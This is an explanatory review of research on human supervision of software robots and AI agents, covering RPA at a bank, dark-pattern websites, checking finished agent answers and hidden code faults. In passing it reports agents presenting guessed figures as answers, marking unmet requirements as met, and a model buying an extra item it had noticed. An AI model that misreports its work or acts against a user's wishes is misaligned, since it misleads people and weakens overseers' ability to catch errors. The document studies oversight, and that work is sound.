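In the Daniels College of Business' *The Daniels Effect*, a co-author of the paper describes a company that got into trouble with its external auditors because it did not know how many robots it had. Almost none of the companies the team surveyed had a framework for developing and managing RPA, so the researchers built one with a Fortune 500 company.

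For *What Do You See in Your Bot?*, Oshri and Plugge (2021) interviewed 15 people at the Dutch bank KAS Bank, which then had five robots working on 20 financial processes. The robots often produced a report, which staff had to check before it went to a client. Staff also repaired the cases that a robot could not finish, for example because a number field contained letters. In a trial, 20 percent of transactions became exceptions. The bank wanted a robot to handle 2,000 transactions a week, so at that rate staff would have had about 400 to repair.

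Repairing 400 exceptions a week should keep employees in practice with at least part of the work. But the robot has already flagged those cases, so repairing them may not help employees notice errors it doesn't flag, such as a plausible but wrong figure in a report.

The KAS Bank interviews also show that supervising the robots required some knowledge staff had never learned from doing the work by hand, so forgetting doesn't fully explain the gaps in their knowledge. Many employees had done that work for over a decade, but they knew mainly their own steps. When the robots arrived, staff became unsure who was responsible for what, and managers found that employees now had to understand the whole process. Oshri and Plugge add that factory workers can see a robot move and adjust to it, while office staff see very little of what a software robot does.

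None of this shows how many errors the staff caught. Waizenegger and Techatassanasoontorn (2022), in *When robots join our team*, also studied employees who worked with RPA, but looked at how they perceived and reacted to the robots. No published study seems to have counted the errors that employees notice or miss while working with an attended robot.

### Lost practice and lost awareness

Researchers described the problems of supervising automation long before RPA existed. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about an "irony of automation": the more an automated system can do, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the system fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents. Endsley and Kiris wrote in 1995 about the related "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which people who only monitor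 a task lose track of what is going on and find it harder to step in.

A clerk who supervises a robot can lose track of its work within minutes, while their skill at doing that work by hand probably fades over months. Either can happen without the other. Someone who entered invoices by hand last week still has the skill, but after ten minutes on the phone they may not know which invoice the robot has reached. Someone who has watched the robot closely for two years may know exactly where it is but have forgotten the tax codes. A clear status display helps a clerk who has lost track, but only regular manual work or training will bring back the tax codes.

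Much of the older research concerned aircraft and industrial plants, where an operator may have only seconds to take over. A clerk can usually stop the robot and look up the procedure, so a slow takeover does less harm in an office. But the clerk first has to notice that something is wrong.

### Watching an agent on deceptive websites

A dark pattern is a website design, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing data, that tricks or pressures people into a choice they would not otherwise make. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built 16 practice websites with one dark pattern each, modelled on shopping, social media and video sites. Twenty-two people did tasks alone on eight of the sites and supervised OpenAI's Operator on the other eight. The researchers did not tell them the study was about dark patterns.

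The supervisors watched recorded videos of Operator at work. They could pause a video, let it continue, or skip the rest, but they could not take over and correct anything. Letting the video continue counted as approval, and skipping the rest counted as disagreement.

Tang and colleagues report that people were less likely to fall for the dark pattern in 14 of the 16 tasks when they supervised, but their table shows an improvement in only 10. In four others, everyone avoided the dark pattern whether or not they were supervising. In the remaining two, supervisors did slightly worse, a difference of about one person per task. Averaged across the tasks, the share of people who avoided it rose from 72 to 85 percent when they supervised.

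This compares supervisors with people working alone, so it doesn't show what a supervisor adds to an agent. An earlier round of the same research helps here, because Operator had gone through all 16 tasks without a supervisor. It avoided the dark pattern in 11 and stopped to ask the user in five. The averages differ sharply between these groups:

| Tasks | Avoided by people alone | Avoided by people supervising |
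|---|---|---|
| 11 that Operator had handled without help | 90% | 98% |
| 5 in which Operator had stopped to ask | 33% | 54% |

In the 11 tasks, the supervisors had little to add because Operator already did the right thing. The other five depended more on human judgement. People did better on those as supervisors than alone, but almost half of them still fell for the dark pattern. About 11 people did each task in each condition, so the figures are rough.

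Part of the improvement came from caution. Participants often ended a task when Operator did something they did not expect, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. Stopping protected them even if they had not recognised the dark pattern. This habit is sensible on an unfamiliar shopping site, but a clerk entering invoices would get little done if they stopped the agent at every oddity.

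Supervising also had drawbacks. Participants tended to look only at what the agent had chosen, and one said of the other products, "I did not even see other ones." They reported noticing no dark pattern in 66 percent of cases, slightly more than the 59 percent when they worked alone. Eight people switched between the agent's written plan and its actions, and often missed some of the actions. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Many were happy to let the agent fill in forms but wanted to choose products and spend money themselves.

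The videos left out the long waits of a real session, when a supervisor might start reading email, so participants probably paid closer attention than real supervisors would. On the other hand, a real supervisor can correct one wrong setting and let the agent carry on, which might prevent some errors without ending the task.

### Checking an agent's finished answers

Many users will return to an agent only when it has finished. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies of how well people then find its mistakes. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. The agent was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that lets a person edit its plan, take over the browser and approve actions that are hard to undo.

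In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, the person and the agent together got a pizza order wrong in one of nine attempts and a list of tuna recipes wrong in five of ten. The third task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of 12 attempts were wrong. In the most common error, which occurred six times, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the correct answer.

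In the second study, participants judged finished answers using three kinds of summary. They recognised 39 percent of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 percent with a short text linked to evidence, and 65 percent with a checklist of what a correct answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's steps looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows those steps. It can show that the agent looked up the aquarium's prices without showing that one price was a guess.

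The third study tested a new display that linked the checklist to the agent's full record. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They used the ordinary record for four and the new display for the other four. Accuracy rose only from 73 to 77 percent. The published figures imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers in both conditions. The gain came from correct answers, of which they rejected two with the ordinary record and none with the new display.

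With the new display, participants' average confidence in wrong answers they had accepted also rose, from 3.6 to 4.8 on a scale from 1 to 7. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect the cause was the green tick marks, which appeared whenever the agent's record listed a requirement as met, even if it was not. Participants who did find an error took 230 seconds on average instead of 271, but with so few people the difference could be due to chance.

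These participants probably tried harder than most users would. They knew their job was to judge the answer, they could use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves.

### Errors that pass every check

The clearest measurement of missed errors comes from programming, where the screen work is different but researchers can plant a known fault and see who finds it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six small Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it was wrong and failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the other two it was wrong but passed the checks, much as the robot's log was full of successful steps when it paid the wrong Harbour Print. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that a pass did not guarantee correct code.

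Participants fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39 percent. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. People who found one hidden fault and missed the other usually reported checking more carefully in the task where they found it.

Programming knowledge helped people fix the hidden faults. Beginners fixed 17 percent, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If this holds for office work, a clerk who knows invoices well will be a better supervisor than one who knows the agent well, and losing process knowledge will make supervision worse.

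People who fixed the hidden fault spent 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing, probably because they were reading or thinking. A company that judged supervisors by their clicks and keystrokes could easily give the best ratings to people who miss faults.

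Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at whether a visible failure makes people more careful afterwards. Participants fixed a hidden fault in 12 of 24 tasks (50 percent) when it came directly after a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 (9 percent) when a task with correct code came in between. Fading caution alone would not explain such a low rate, because participants who had not yet seen a visible failure in that round fixed 39 percent. Chance probably accounts for part of the drop, since those 11 tasks came from only six people, but the difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

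### Planning, watching and taking over

Supervisors can also act before the agent starts. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of dividing the work between agent and supervisor, with 48 people on live websites. The agent took fewer problematic actions when people supervised it through a plan, but planning helped people much less with correcting a problematic action once it had appeared on the screen. For example, a clerk who agrees on a plan to use only suppliers already on file may prevent a fraudulent payment, but may still miss one that the agent is about to make anyway.

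Outside controlled experiments, people differ widely in how closely they supervise. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) describes four patterns, ranging from hands-off supervision to full takeover. It draws on 400 sessions with real users, containing more than 4,200 human and agent actions. Users stepped in when the agent ignored a requirement, such as a $100 price limit for shoes, or when it repeated the same useless action. Some took control early because they feared a mistake they couldn't undo. Others realised what they wanted only when they saw the agent do something else, such as being about to buy the wrong brand of toothpaste when they hadn't named one. The sessions can't show how often people should have intervened but didn't.

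Developers who use agents at work have found ways to supervise them with less effort. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, June 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. The developers restricted the agent before giving it a task, worked out a plan with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. They also took shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues call this "efficient, not perfect" oversight. According to Mitchell and colleagues, who also draw on these interviews, some developers assumed that the agent would do what its plan described.

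These were mostly very experienced programmers, and their shortcuts make sense when tests are good and mistakes are easy to fix. But relying on passed tests lets through faults like those in the Python experiment. An RPA supervisor who sees "Job successful" and moves on is taking the same shortcut.

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) examines supervision in scientific work, including fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. According to a summary from the Social Science Research Council, a supervisor needs to know what the system can do, see what it is doing, be able to control it, and act in time. The people in the other studies each lacked something on this list. Staff at KAS Bank could see little of the robots' work. The participants who watched Operator could see its work but had almost no control over it. The programmers with the Python tasks had full control and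 could take as long as they liked, but most still missed the hidden faults.

### The case that supervision helps

A supervisor who catches half the errors is still useful if the errors are serious. In the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants rejected 13 of 24 wrong answers. If an agent prepares a $94,000 payment to a new account, even a modest chance of stopping a mistake is worth a few minutes of review.

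People are also good at noticing a result that clearly differs from what they wanted. One of the dark patterns secretly added a second item to the shopping cart. Of the people who worked alone, 70 percent avoided it, and every supervisor did. Some of the AI models in the earlier tests bought the extra item anyway, including one that had noted the duplicate in its own reasoning. (Those models are now old, and current ones would probably do better.)

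Supervisors can also improve. In the Python experiment, participants fixed 28 percent of the hidden faults in the first three tasks. After seeing how their solutions had performed, they fixed 51 percent in the next three. It's unclear whether practice or feedback helped, because participants had both, but their attention did not simply decline over the session.

One reason for supervision is that users often have not decided what they want, and better models will not change that. The Seattle Aquarium charges Washington State residents a different price, and participants disagreed about which days' prices to use. One participant received five of the six matching recipes and thought that was good enough. An agent can ask about such things, but somebody has to be there to answer.

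Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also cite research by Shao and others in which people and agents together performed better than agents alone. Because that collaboration includes supplying missing information, the result is stronger evidence for supervision in this broader sense than for error-spotting.

### The case that supervision decays

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising an automated system gradually makes people worse at supervising it. When an agent takes over a task, its user has fewer occasions to look for evidence, question a result or practise the skill. Approving one request after another also makes the user pay less attention. The user is then less able to judge the agent's work and has less reason to try, because the agent is usually right.

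Some evidence supports each step. Before the Python experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One described checking the system's work at first, then handing everything over once it did well. Another felt that their coding skills were "getting rusty". In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, a third of the programmers reported becoming less careful about permission requests. The interviews by Eulerich and colleagues point to the same loss of skill in accounting, where the robots follow fixed scripts. At GSA, the weekly log reviews never took place, even at the start.

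However, checking less can be reasonable. Most of the 12 users adjusted their effort to the stakes and to their experience with the tool. If a robot's error rate falls from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, a clerk who checks fewer invoices may be using their time well. It becomes a problem if the clerk also checks less when the payment is large, or can no longer tell when the robot has started to go wrong. Neither a survey nor a count of how often people check can distinguish these cases.

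Much of the research that Mitchell and colleagues cite in their position paper concerns other kinds of automation or AI chatbots. Nobody seems to have repeatedly tested the same supervisors of a computer-operating agent over months. Their argument is plausible, particularly about skill, but the size of the effect is unknown. They recommend that companies rotate supervisors, train them to recognise fatigue and keep their skills in use, which would be reasonable even if the decay were mild.

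### From an hour in the laboratory to months at a desk

In both the interviews with RPA staff and the experiments with agents, people dealt fairly well with obvious errors, such as an exception or a failed check, but much less well with a wrong result that looked finished. Both also suggest that a supervisor has to know the task itself, although Citibank's payment showed that that knowledge is not always enough.

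The RPA interviews cover people who have worked beside robots in real jobs, but they do not measure how often those people caught errors. The experiments do, but their sessions lasted only about an hour, which is too short to show whether someone forgets how to do a task over two years. An hour is long enough to show lost awareness, narrow attention and misplaced confidence, which can all appear within minutes.

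Errors were also far more common in the experiments than they are in routine work. The review time per error caught is *t* / (*p* × *d*), where *t* is the time spent on each item, *p* is the share of items that are wrong and *d* is the share of errors noticed. With Magentic-UI's ordinary record, participants spent about 3.9 minutes per answer, half of the answers were wrong, and participants caught 13 of 24 errors, so each error caught took about 14 minutes of review. In the earlier invoice example, only 1 invoice in 200 was wrong. At the same review speed and detection rate, catching one error would take about 24 hours.

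A clerk would check a familiar invoice faster than those participants checked an unfamiliar question, but would probably also pay less attention with so few errors to find. Current models make fewer mistakes than the ones in these experiments, some of which date from 2024. That is good for users, but it is harder to stay alert for rarer mistakes.

People who supervise a robot routinely have some advantages that the experiments left out. The clerk knows the suppliers, remembers roughly what they usually charge, and may have to explain a wrong payment to a manager. Over months, the clerk can also learn where a particular robot tends to fail. That knowledge may be less useful with a browser agent, whose mistakes can vary more.

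This kind of learning depends on finding out about errors. The programmers saw their results after three tasks, whereas a clerk who approves a payment to the wrong Harbour Print may not find out until the right one complains. The clerk could learn less from months of supervision without such feedback than from one hour in the experiment, and might mainly come to believe that nothing goes wrong.

A company could measure the share of errors its own clerk notices by mixing test invoices with known errors into the queue and blocking them before payment. About 96 test invoices would be enough to estimate this share to within 10 percentage points, which would take about four weeks at five a day. The test errors would roughly double the number of errors in the invoice example, which might make the clerk more alert than usual, so the share they normally notice could be somewhat lower. Repeating the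 test a year later would show whether the clerk's supervision had got better or worse.
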